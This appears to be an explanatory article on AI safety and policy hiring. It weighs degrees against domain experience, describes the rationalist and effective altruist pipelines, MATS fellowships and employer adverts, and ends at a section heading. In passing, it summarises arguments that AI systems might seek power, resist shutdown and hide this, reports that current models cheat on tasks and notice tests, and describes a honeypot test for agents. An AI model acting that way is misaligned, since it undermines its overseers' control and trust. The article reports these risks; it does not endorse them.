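# Credentials versus domain experience in AI safety and policy hiring

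## What is the dispute about, and who is involved?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Twenty years ago only a handful of people did this as a job. Today AI companies, universities, charities and the governments of the United States and Britain employ staff to do it. Some test new AI models for dangerous behaviour, and others draft rules that AI companies may have to follow, so their mistakes could affect many people.

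In most high-stakes work, employers insist on proof of competence. Surgeons hold licences, and a government department hiring a chief lawyer looks for someone who has practised law. AI safety has no licence or standard degree. Many people in the field came from the rationalist community or effective altruism, two overlapping movements that took the dangers of advanced AI seriously before most academics or officials did.

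cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists funded programmes open to outsiders and notes that most require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. Yet lawyers, civil servants and managers with fifteen or more years of work experience describe months of unsuccessful applications. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), by a contractor who spent part of spring 2026 mapping the field, reports that newcomers had mostly been programmers and others in related work, people just starting their careers, or members of the rationalist community. The contractor calls getting a lawyer or an actuary to switch fields "a serious lift".

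Defenders of this way of hiring say that employers in a new field have little choice, because nobody can have twenty years' experience in work that barely existed ten years ago. To critics, it looks as if like-minded people are hiring one another and presenting that as good judgement.

### The two communities

The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, an online forum that opened in 2009. Its best-known early writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, never attended high school or university. In 2000 he had co-founded the non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Members tried to reason better by noticing their own biases, assigning probabilities to their beliefs and revising them when new evidence came in. Yudkowsky argued that an AI far more capable than people would not share human values by default, and that nobody yet knew how to make it share them.

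Effective altruism (EA) tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It dates to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asked members to pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Members first asked how many lives a given sum could save, and some then asked the same question about the far future. They reasoned that if a catastrophe could end humanity, even a small cut in its probability might do more good than almost anything else money could buy, and they saw AI as one of the likelier causes. Many took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because, Forlini writes, they believed that AI could benefit humanity and that it might also cause harm.

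*Loss of control*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, is a good source for the current argument. It begins by observing that companies are building systems able to pursue long-term goals, and that developers cannot be sure which goals a system has picked up in training. Whatever those goals are, having power and avoiding being switched off would help to achieve them. A capable enough system might therefore work against human control and hide this until it was too late to stop. According to the guide, AI systems do exploit loopholes, cheat on tasks and sometimes recognise that they are being tested, but there is no substantial evidence so far that they hold coherent, open-ended goals of their own or are systematically trying to undermine human control. 80,000 Hours calls the case for extreme risk strong but not decisive. Nora Belrose and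 Quintin Pope, two of the sceptics it cites, argue that AI is easy to control but still put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at around 1%.

The worry rests on a chain of argument and only part of the evidence one would want, which affects hiring. No settled discipline teaches all its graduates the case and its weak points. An employer who thinks this knowledge matters has to look for it elsewhere, and one obvious place is among people who have spent years arguing about the case on LessWrong.

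The rationalist and effective altruist communities overlap heavily, though nobody can say by how much because neither has a definitive membership list. Their forums share software and many writers and readers. But rationalists need not give money away, and plenty of effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals rather than AI. Effective altruists disagree about how much of the movement's resources should go to AI. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Ballan) reports on a survey that asked roughly 1,850 members how EA should divide its resources between causes. People outside the two communities are also involved in the debate over AI. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing ideologies where many people see only two sides, and features figures as different as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the political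 strategist Steve Bannon.

Of the 2,078 respondents to the 2024 EA Survey of effective altruists, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women and 75% were white. Their average age was 32.4. Politically, 70% leaned left, 11.9% were in the centre, 7.3% called themselves libertarian and 4.5% leaned right. This helps explain why the movement is, as Forlini observes, an easy target for the Trump administration officials who now attack it by name. The sample may not represent the movement, whose true make-up is unknown, because people chose whether to answer and less committed members were probably less likely to do so. The survey also covers effective altruists in general, most of whom may have nothing to do with AI.

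Among its respondents who named a university, about 30% had attended one in the world's top 25, and almost 80% one in the top 200. If the effective altruists in AI safety resemble the rest, many have good degrees, which complicates the usual story about unqualified insiders. But they often lack the specific degree or professional experience that a post would normally require. The respondents' average age was 32, so few can have had a long career in any field.

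### The work, and how many people do it

Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. In a typical task, a researcher might set an AI agent to work in a simulated company network, leave a file of fake passwords where the agent will come across it, and record whether the agent opens the file when its job gives it no reason to. The researcher then does the more tedious work of running the test several hundred times with varied instructions, to find out whether the behaviour is real or an accident of wording.

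AI policy is work on laws, standards and government decisions about AI. An ordinary task might be writing a four-page memo for a legislator on whether a bill should require developers to submit evidence of safety before they release a model. The writer has to know what evidence a developer could produce, which agency would read it, and what objections companies will raise.

Technical AI safety and AI policy both cover a wide range of jobs. The technical approaches that 80,000 Hours lists include studying a model's inner workings, formally proving that a system will behave as intended, and protecting model files from theft. Its policy list includes liability law, controls on AI chips, and international treaties. A lawyer could do some of this work well, and a security engineer or former diplomat could do other parts, but no one could do it all. So any general claim that AI safety needs PhDs,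 or that it needs people from government, will be wrong about many of the jobs. Some jobs also combine technical and policy work. 80,000 Hours points to a need for people in government who can design policy that works technically, and very few careers prepare anyone for that.

80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A 2025 count found 1,100, of whom roughly 600 did technical work and 500 did policy and other non-technical work. That count covered only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, and 80,000 Hours now thinks the true number working on major AI risks is a few thousand. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

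The number of people in the field is hard to estimate more precisely than "a few thousand". *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*, which mapped the field for MATS (a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers), found one person listed in a high position at four organisations, so it is easy to count people twice. Contractors tend not to be listed anywhere. Some organisations also devote only part of their effort to AI. One programme for young researchers puts perhaps 10 to 25% of its funding and effort into people who work on AI risk, and it is unclear how many of its staff a census should include.

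If the rough figures are right and the field has grown from some hundreds of people to some thousands since 2022, most of them have worked in it for less than five years. Hardly any applicants have a long record in AI safety itself, so recruiters have to judge them by something else.

### Four things a recruiter might look for

Credentials are formal qualifications, such as degrees, professional licences and academic posts. They are appealing because a stranger can verify them in minutes.

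Domain experience means years of work in a relevant profession, such as software engineering, government or law. It is harder to assess than a degree, because ten years in a ministry may have taught someone a great deal or very little.

Context is knowledge of a field's current arguments, people, organisations and unwritten rules. The field may be AI safety, but it may also be government, where a newcomer can waste a year by sending a good proposal to the wrong office. People often confuse context with mission alignment, which is agreement with an organisation's aims. In AI safety and policy hiring, this usually means concern about catastrophic risks from AI. A lobbyist who opposes all AI regulation may know the arguments for it well, and so have excellent context but no mission alignment.

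Wealth is the money that an applicant has or controls. Employers do not list it in job adverts, but it can pay for months of unpaid preparation and can also bring influence directly. The MATS contractor asked why certain names kept turning up at different organisations and was told that these people had long funded many of those organisations, and that the funding had often led to a leadership or advisory role.

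A hypothetical applicant, Ruth, shows how these can conflict. She is 44 and wants to run a project at a small AI safety charity in London on incident reporting, which is how AI companies should tell the government when a system does something dangerous. She spent sixteen years at an aviation regulator, where she wrote the rules under which airlines report near misses, so her domain experience is close to ideal. Her credentials are thin, since her only qualification is a history degree. She read her first book on AI risk last year and has never heard of the incident reporting proposals that everyone at the charity has already argued over. But she knows which officials can block a proposal and what frightens them. Her context is therefore poor for AI safety but excellent for government. She is very worried about AI, so alignment is no obstacle. She also has a mortgage and two children, and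 cannot take three months without pay to catch up on her reading.

A university institute might rule her out because of her degree, but a ministry might well want her. The charity has a harder choice because its other finalist is 26, has followed the AI safety debate since school and has never worked with a regulator. It has to guess which of them could more quickly learn what the other knows, and how much damage each would do while learning. Much of the dispute over hiring comes from different guesses about this.

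### Getting hired and doing well

Arguments on this subject tend to confuse what gets people hired with what makes them good at the work. Hiring records and job adverts can be good evidence of the first, but they are much weaker evidence of the second. If a charity hires the 26-year-old over Ruth, that is evidence of what the charity values, but it may have chosen the worse candidate.

Looking back at a mid-2022 guide to careers in the field, the MATS contractor imagines that those who followed it are now among the most impactful people in the world, and remarks that a 20-year-old with no relevant technical skills could by now be a foundational figure. If so, these early entrants owe their standing partly to having joined when hardly anyone else wanted the jobs. So few experienced engineers or officials applied that no one knows whether they would have done better.

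Comparing existing staff can also mislead. Suppose an employer gives every applicant the same test but favors those with PhDs, requiring 60 marks out of 100 from them and 80 from everyone else. Anyone who then studies the staff will find that those without PhDs have higher scores, and may conclude that doctorates are useless or even harmful, although the gap comes entirely from the hiring rule. To learn what a PhD is worth, one would need to know how the rejected applicants would have performed, and employers almost never find that out.

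Good work is also hard to recognise in this field. A researcher's test may miss a dangerous model without anyone noticing for a year. A policy adviser may help pass a law, but nobody can tell whether it made a catastrophe less likely. Because results are so slow and unclear, employers get little feedback when they hire badly, and a hiring practice can last for years whether or not it works.

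## How did rationalists and effective altruists come to work in technical AI safety?

In the 2000s there were hardly any jobs in technical AI safety. The 2025 count of the field lists 70 organisations doing technical work, and only five of them existed before 2015. The oldest is Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Donations funded it, so it could hire people university departments would not have considered.

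Universities mostly avoided AI safety. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". (Transformer is an AI publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.) Some academics did take it seriously. In a 2003 paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up everything it can reach, including people, to make more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre on the problem at Berkeley in 2016. But a student in 2005 who wanted to write a thesis on controlling advanced AI would have had trouble finding a supervisor.

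People taught themselves AI safety and argued about it in public. Many of today's prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with bringing them into the field. Nobody needed a degree to post on LessWrong. Readers could judge the arguments for themselves, and the group was so small that someone who kept making good ones soon became known to the few people with jobs to offer. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, still works much like this. Writers have to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and the moderators say that working on AI alignment professionally is not enough.

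This kind of reputation counted for much less outside the community. Krueger wrote in 2023 that researchers outside academia tended to give three reasons for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they were too busy, and they did not know how to write machine learning papers. The last reason, a gap in training, did little harm while the readers who mattered were all on the same forum, but it left academics with no familiar way to tell good work from bad.

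### Career advice, grants and introductions

A few people had already volunteered to work on AI safety, but 80,000 Hours made the process more like recruitment. It told graduates to look for problems that were important, tractable and neglected. AI safety scored well on neglect because so few people worked on it. This gave readers of 80,000 Hours a reason to enter a field whose lack of a career ladder would have deterred a cautious graduate. Lack of training was also less of a handicap when there were few trained competitors.

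In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya Bergal, reports that a quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. Only 2% named MATS, which was still new. 60% named something that Bergal's team at Open Philanthropy was funding. The team wanted the survey partly as a check on its own grants, and it chose whom to ask, so someone who came to AI safety from an ordinary engineering job without meeting an effective altruist was probably less likely to be included.

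80,000 Hours also helps employers find candidates. *Fill out this census of everyone interested in reducing catastrophic AI risks* invites people to submit a CV or LinkedIn profile, which the organisers pass to AI safety groups that are hiring and to people seeking a co-founder. 80,000 Hours now collects these details through its own website. Newcomers without contacts can therefore reach employers through the organisers, but only if they find the form, which is easier for people who already read the relevant forums.

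80,000 Hours' job board has caused an argument inside the community. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, a forum post, accuses OpenAI of recklessness and of neglecting safety, and objects to giving it free help with recruitment. The person who runs the board replied that a listing is not an endorsement, and that the board had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. 80,000 Hours also no longer looks only for students. Its current advice, *What should you do next?*, asks readers early on whether they have skills or a job in fields such as law, finance or education.

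Advice would have achieved less without money. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, much of it to programmes that bring people into the field. The Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, also made grants for a short time in 2022, but closed when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. Small grants to individuals could matter a good deal. In 2022, a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is run by effective altruists, let Marius Hobbhahn start safety research alongside his machine learning PhD. He later paused the PhD and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

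Bergal also collected career stories, most of which involve personal introductions. At a retreat, one student, Max, met a researcher who offered him a job teaching at a machine learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. Max had three weeks to learn the material. He expected to be in California for three days, stayed six weeks, and took a semester off for an internship at Redwood. While there he got to know Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who offered him a job by the time he graduated. Adam, a Harvard student, met Redwood's Buck Shlegeris at a retreat, did MATS at Redwood and stayed on.

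At each of these steps, somebody had watched the candidate work, or at least talked to him at length, before deciding whether to take a risk on him. An employer learns things this way that a transcript leaves out. But Bergal picked people she already thought were doing high-impact work, so the collection omits students who presumably attended the same retreats and impressed nobody, or impressed everyone and then did mediocre research.

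### OpenAI and Anthropic

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the literature on AI doom helped inspire Altman. Seven people who had worked at OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies had safety researchers from early on, and for a while the work there could be quite academic. Jacob Hilton, who was at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that there was still space for research with no obvious commercial use even as the business side grew.

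These companies changed where the jobs were. Less than a decade ago, an academic could train a language model on a handful of GPU chips. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 of them. Pay also shifted in the companies' favor, and the average stipend for a computer science PhD is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. The shift helped people with unusual CVs, because a university post in computer science normally requires a doctorate and publications, while a manager at a young company can hire anyone who seems able to do the work.

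People whom the hiring manager already knew also had an advantage. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that he can just message an acquaintance, but with a stranger, "I'm like, 'Well, now I have to vet you.'" Employers would normally rely partly on a degree for that vetting, but in this field they often rely on a mutual friend instead. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has recruited from the leading AI companies and from 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, another funder with ties to effective altruism.

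Altair has a point about time, since a team of five cannot spend a month assessing 300 strangers. But the team saves that time by ignoring most of them, and one of the 300 may have been better than the acquaintance.

### MATS

The fellowships of the 2020s gave people without contacts in AI safety a way to make some. Full-time students at Stanford started one of these fellowships, MATS, which has run since late 2021. Fellows spend ten to twelve weeks on a research project, in Berkeley or London or occasionally online, under a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood. A research manager helps them scope the project and keep it moving.

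MATS's twelve-week programme in summer 2026 offered a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing time, housing, meals and travel. The autumn programme lasted ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month. MATS now advertises $1,600 a week on its website, but the same page still lists $1,250 further down. About three-quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months, so a fellow can do paid AI safety research for more than a year before needing a permanent job.

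Getting into MATS has become much harder. It first opened applications to everyone in summer 2022 and accepted 33% of applicants. By summer 2025 the rate was 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application. That summer's programme had 98 fellows, which implies about 2,300 applicants. The rate for summer 2026 was about 5%, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*. MATS has grown too, with more than 700 alumni by late 2026 and three programmes a year instead of two, but applications grew faster.

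A place at MATS has therefore become a credential in a field that grew up without them. In 2022 it showed that someone cared about the problem and had heard of a new, little-known programme. Today an employer can treat it much like a degree from a famous university, as proof that the person got through a selection process that rejected 95% of applicants.

MATS fellows also leave with evidence of what they can do. Robert Krzyzanowski, now at Poseidon Research, says he arrived with few relevant skills and left with a broad base of collaborators and research results that others could judge. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who has no academic background, says he felt listened to and supported. MATS chose these testimonials for its own website, so they show that such routes exist but are weak evidence of how common they are. Anthropic runs its own fellowship and reports that over 35% of past fellows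 joined the company full-time.

In autumn 2025 MATS reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that more than 200 were at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND, Redwood, METR and Apollo. It also reported that 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that were still active.

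The 80% figure excludes everyone who finished in 2025 or later, which is reasonable because many of them would still have been on extensions or looking for work. But this means it covers only people who entered the field when there was less competition for jobs. It also doesn't show what they would have done without MATS. MATS applicants already want to work on AI safety, and mentors pick those who look most likely to succeed at it.

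Hobbhahn had a safety grant before he joined MATS in early 2023, so he would probably have counted as a success even without the programme. Yet he says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because its founders needed to know and trust one another before they started an organisation. If he is right, MATS changed what he did far more than whether he worked in the field, and a placement rate cannot detect that. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and follow both groups for several years.

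### More fellows than jobs

MATS is one of many such programmes, and people often use one to get into another. *Roadmap through AI safety programs* arranges them as a ladder, from hackathons and short courses to part-time online fellowships such as SPAR, and then to full-time ones such as MATS. SPAR accepted about 20% of applicants in autumn 2025. Of the more than 600 alumni of various programmes in the dataset behind *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 13 had moved directly between SPAR and MATS.

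An estimate from spring 2026 put the number of people finishing research fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500. The 2025 count found about 600 people doing technical AI safety work. The workforce was growing by 21% a year, which would mean roughly 125 new posts annually. Even if the count missed most of the field, as 80,000 Hours now thinks it did, people finishing fellowships would still far outnumber new posts.

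If 2,000 fellows found work in AI safety at the MATS rate of 80%, they would fill 1,600 jobs in a year, more than the 1,100 in the whole 2025 count. So either the field is growing much faster than anyone has measured, or most programmes place a much smaller share of their fellows than MATS does. The second seems more likely, though some of the 2,000 are still students who don't want a job yet, and anyone who does two fellowships in a year may be counted twice. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* lists long-term retention among its open questions.

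The jobs on offer also tend not to suit people leaving a fellowship. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* covers 69 advertised roles at eight AI safety organisations, where titles such as director or head of department far outnumber those open to beginners. Only 11 of the adverts give a minimum number of years' experience, with a median of four. Adverts are an incomplete guide, because organisations fill many posts through their networks without advertising. But a fellow seeking one of those posts is competing with 2,000 others who have also spent the year making contacts.

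This makes the early entrants' timing look even luckier. Someone with modest qualifications who applied to MATS in 2022 had a one in three chance of getting in, and then entered a field with few rivals for each post. Someone with the same abilities who applied three years later would probably have been rejected. Some of the early entrants now choose the next generation. Hobbhahn, for example, runs Apollo and has been a MATS mentor. MATS has also opened a residency for senior researchers that pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, which suggests that it too sees experience as the scarcer quality.

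### A philosopher at Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith was a graduate student in philosophy before he joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the start of 2019. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says he worked on, and later led, a team that investigated the beliefs behind the foundation's spending on AI. The team's early summary of those beliefs was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He wrote long public reports on how much computing power would match a human brain, and on whether AI systems might seek power or deceive their developers. He left at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the document describing that character.

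Carlsmith was a fairly obvious candidate for his job at Anthropic, though his career would look strange to a recruiter at an ordinary software company. Anthropic wanted help deciding what values and personality a machine should have, and he was a philosopher who had spent nearly seven years writing about how such machines might go wrong. His case is good evidence that a safety team can use people from outside engineering, but it doesn't support hiring a philosopher to do an engineer's work.

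His early start and connections also mattered. Open Philanthropy paid him to think about AI for years when few other employers would have, and he says people in AI often tell him they wish they had the same time and space. But he did not have to rely on friends to vouch for him. His team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow its reasoning and say where it went wrong, even if they did not trust the foundation's staff. Anyone at Anthropic could read seven years of his arguments before hiring him and learn more than most employers learn from a degree.

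### The charge of a closed community

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, began looking at this community in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton. They started by asking who was doing the AI safety work that the FTX Future Fund paid for. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) then examined the community's forums and career advice, its forecasts about AI, its research papers and its prize competitions. They wanted to know how the community sustains itself and how its moral beliefs become technical proposals and policy advice.

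They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, decides on a career reducing AI risk and ends up building language models at a tech company. The story closely resembles the real ones Bergal collected. Hobbhahn was handed *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, and Adam found most of his close friends through a campus reading group. The movement's critics and its largest funder agree about how people get in but disagree about whether it is healthy.

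Ahmed and colleagues argue that community-building and research reinforce each other. The groups that recruit people also shape which questions the recruits study and which answers seem plausible to them, and the recruits then carry those ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed criticised the community more directly in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. She said that members build quickly on one another's forum posts without peer review, come from a narrow set of disciplines and borrow selectively from others. She also wants the field's leading figures to say publicly what would be lost if they were wrong. She also said that most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest, and that not all of them considered themselves effective altruists.

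The complaint about missing outside checks has some support. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is tiny, and Navaie coded it alone. The measure is also harsh, since nobody has had much time to replicate a new paper's results. Comparing these papers with ten ordinary machine learning papers would help show whether the problem is specific to AI safety.

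The study by Ahmed and colleagues drew little response on LessWrong. When someone posted its abstract and introduction there, one reader complained that the text was hard to get through and that its main point was unclear. No one in the thread answered its argument about closed networks.

Elsewhere, researchers have offered the better defence that outside review is too slow. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he likened to three years anywhere else. This is a fair reason to publish online first, as most machine learning researchers now do, but a weaker reason to avoid outsiders altogether, because a sceptical academic can read a draft in a week. Some insiders agree with the critics. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?*, which draws on 17 interviews, reports complaints that the field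 is too insular and that it is too close to the leading AI companies.

The community has also changed since Ahmed's team began. About half of MATS fellows now come from outside the United States. Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer that AI safety has become a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. Most of the roughly 2,300 applicants to MATS in summer 2025 cannot have been friends of the selectors. But the selectors are still largely established researchers in the field, and a newcomer's best chance is to propose work that one of them already thinks is worth doing.

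## Does technical AI safety work require a degree?

Anthropic tells applicants that it cares about what they can do, not where they learned to do it. According to its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the company's technical staff have PhDs, about half had no machine learning experience before they joined, and some never went to college.

About half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs, compared with about 2% of American adults. That doesn't prove a doctorate helps applicants get hired, because the people who apply to an AI company aren't a random sample of adults. A staff that is half PhDs would suggest that a PhD was a slight handicap if 70% of applicants had one, and a big advantage if 20% did. Outsiders can't tell whether a PhD helps without knowing the share of applicants who have one.

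The half of Anthropic's technical staff with PhDs may also overlap with the half who were new to machine learning. A physicist with a doctorate who had never trained a model belongs to both. If there are 100 technical staff, and 30 of the 50 with PhDs were new to machine learning, then so were 20 of the 50 without PhDs. Those 20 would be the best evidence that an outsider can be hired on ability alone, but Anthropic's figures are consistent with any number from 0 to 50. The figures also cover all technical staff, many of whom don't work on safety.

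On its careers page, Anthropic suggests putting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source code at the top of a CV. It also advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews and can still do research. Engineers are authors on all of the company's papers, often first authors, so someone without a PhD can start in an engineering job and move towards research.

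### What employers ask for

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, an advert for a job developing new models at a salary of at least $340,000, lists a master's degree or PhD among the qualifications. Further down, the company accepts a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, which Anthropic (2026) gives elsewhere as its minimum for full-time staff. The advanced degree therefore looks like a preference, though the first list could deter good programmers who don't have one.

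OpenAI's requirements vary by team. Its listing for *Researcher, Alignment Science* names no degree. The company wants people who have trained, tested or debugged large models themselves, and it counts programming competitions and maths contests as evidence of ability. For *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, it would like "a Ph.D. or other degree" in computer science or a related field, which a bachelor's degree would satisfy. The experience it looks for is harder to meet, because someone fresh from a doctorate in machine learning could easily lack both the two years in AI safety and the four in research engineering that it sets as minimums.

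Google DeepMind distinguishes more clearly between engineers and scientists. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) sets the minimum at a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, plus three years in software or machine learning. *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) lists a PhD only among the preferred qualifications. But *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) calls for a PhD or equivalent practical experience, six years' work on machine learning and language models, and at least one scientific publication.

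Google DeepMind's AGI safety team has also published a less formal notice, in which it names no degree and says there is no one "type" it is looking for. Mission alignment is first on its list of what it wants. The team asks applicants whose past jobs were unrelated to extreme risks from AI to explain why they want to switch. Applicants may use AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and the team expects most who don't to fail. Someone who began a five-year PhD in 2021 started before ChatGPT existed and will have had to learn to use these agents during the degree.

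Chughtai (2024), in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, describes government agencies as substantially more credentialist than small start-ups. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advert for a team that studies whether safety tests can still be trusted, does not mention a degree. The institute asks for a record of good work, which may include blog posts. It also wants its scientists to have "research taste", the ability to pick problems worth working on and avoid dead ends.

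The AI Security Institute's job listing for *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* again does not mention degrees, though few people can have learned the machine learning and computational biology the job requires without years of formal study. Applicants must, however, obtain Developed Vetting, a high level of security clearance that typically requires about ten years' residence in Britain and that strong published work cannot replace.

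Engineering posts rarely require an advanced degree, and senior research posts are the most likely to. Fellowships are the most open to people without one. Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship that they don't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning, and successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI (2026) says its safety fellowship prioritises research ability, technical judgement and execution over specific credentials. But it requires references, so a self-taught applicant has to find someone whose opinion the selectors will trust, whereas a doctoral student already has a supervisor.

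These adverts show only which applicants an employer will consider. A recruiter with 500 applications for one post may still interview the people with PhDs first.

### For and against a PhD

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) makes the fullest case for a doctorate. They accept that most jobs in AI safety don't need one, and that a good engineering team will teach someone to build things faster. Their case for a PhD applies to research leads, who come up with ideas, choose which to test and decide what to do about the results.

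This kind of judgement is hard to learn alone. Testing a single idea can take six months, so a lone researcher might test only ten in five years. An experienced supervisor can often tell straight away that an idea is unpromising and explain why. A student who proposes one idea a week would get about 250 verdicts in five years. These verdicts are predictions and can be wrong, but the student also learns how several good researchers think, and eventually when to disagree with them.

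Doctoral students also pick up more mundane habits. Beneath the essay by Gleave and colleagues, a commenter defending PhDs mentions comparing results with a baseline, repeating an experiment with different random starting points, and reporting how uncertain the results are. The commenter often finds these missing from AI safety research by people who have had neither a PhD nor close mentoring. As the commenter admits, it's hard to know how much the PhD itself contributes, because universities may be admitting people who would have become good researchers anyway.

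Some benefits of a PhD have little to do with learning. Anyone who wants to become a professor needs one. Chughtai also recommends that people who have just finished MATS and have no firm plans apply, because a funded PhD is more stable than a series of short research grants. Applying costs around $80 per university, and a student can leave if something better turns up. One reader of his post adds that studying in the United States is among the easiest ways for someone with an unusual work history to gain a long-term right to work there. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for its fellows, so for a programmer in Lagos, a funded American PhD might be more realistic than a four-month fellowship in Berkeley that requires a work permit in advance.

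*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is an essay by someone who started a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany and quit. Its main complaints are that a PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country, and that a supervisor with many students may know little about each one's work. University researchers also have no inside access to the most advanced models, and the writer regularly dropped ideas for experiments for lack of computing power. Someone at an AI company hears about new safety problems as they arise, while an academic may spend years on a problem that turns out not to matter in practice.

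The same essay calls machine learning and AI safety "very non-credentialist", and notes that the people leading interpretability research (the study of models' inner workings) at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. These are two well-known exceptions, so they are weak evidence about an ordinary applicant's chances. Gleave and colleagues have the impression that most research leads at the companies do have PhDs.

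The two essays largely agree on the importance of the supervisor. Gleave and colleagues think most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and many doctoral students get more than that. But if the supervisor doesn't understand AI safety, much of their argument fails, because the student gets 250 verdicts from someone who can't tell which ideas matter for safety. They concede that a PhD by default does very little to teach students to tell which ideas matter. They would also choose an engineering job at a top safety non-profit over a PhD in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety.

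The other difficulty is that becoming a research lead typically takes around five years. Gleave and colleagues admit this is unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world sooner, but say that someone with ten years left would still have five to use the training. One reader objected that "within ten years" could mean next year. Another replied that a PhD might triple the quality of someone's research, in which case they could still produce more in half the time.

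Suppose there are T years left in which research can help. Someone who starts immediately does T units of work, while someone who first spends five years on a PhD and then works three times as well does 3 × (T − 5). The PhD leads to more work only if T is more than seven and a half years. If it doubles the quality of the work instead, T has to be more than ten. This calculation underestimates the PhD's value because it counts everything the student does in those five years as worthless, and a student with the right supervisor could be doing safety research throughout. But the tripling is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it.

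As Alex Lawsen's *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) points out, many paths don't require a PhD, so it looks like a mistake to start one before checking whether it's possible to go straight into the work. A few months of job applications take much less time than a doctorate, and people would learn more about their own prospects from applying than from reading essays on the question.

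### What MATS alumni studied

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for another 40% and a PhD for 20%. Most had no doctorate, but almost all had a degree, so Feuillade-Montixi, the MATS fellow with no academic background, was unusual even within MATS.

MATS reports that 48% of the 63 fellows in its winter 2023–24 programme were working towards a degree. Among those who stayed for the spring 2024 extension, it later found 22% pursuing a PhD. These fellows used the programme to supplement a doctorate or to find out whether they wanted one.

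PhDs are much rarer among the alumni than among Anthropic's technical staff. This may mean that a doctorate helps people get from a fellowship to a job at a leading company. The difference may also just reflect age, since many alumni haven't had time to finish a PhD. The survey's totals also don't show whether the alumni with PhDs found better jobs or did better work than the others.

### Are fellowships the new degrees?

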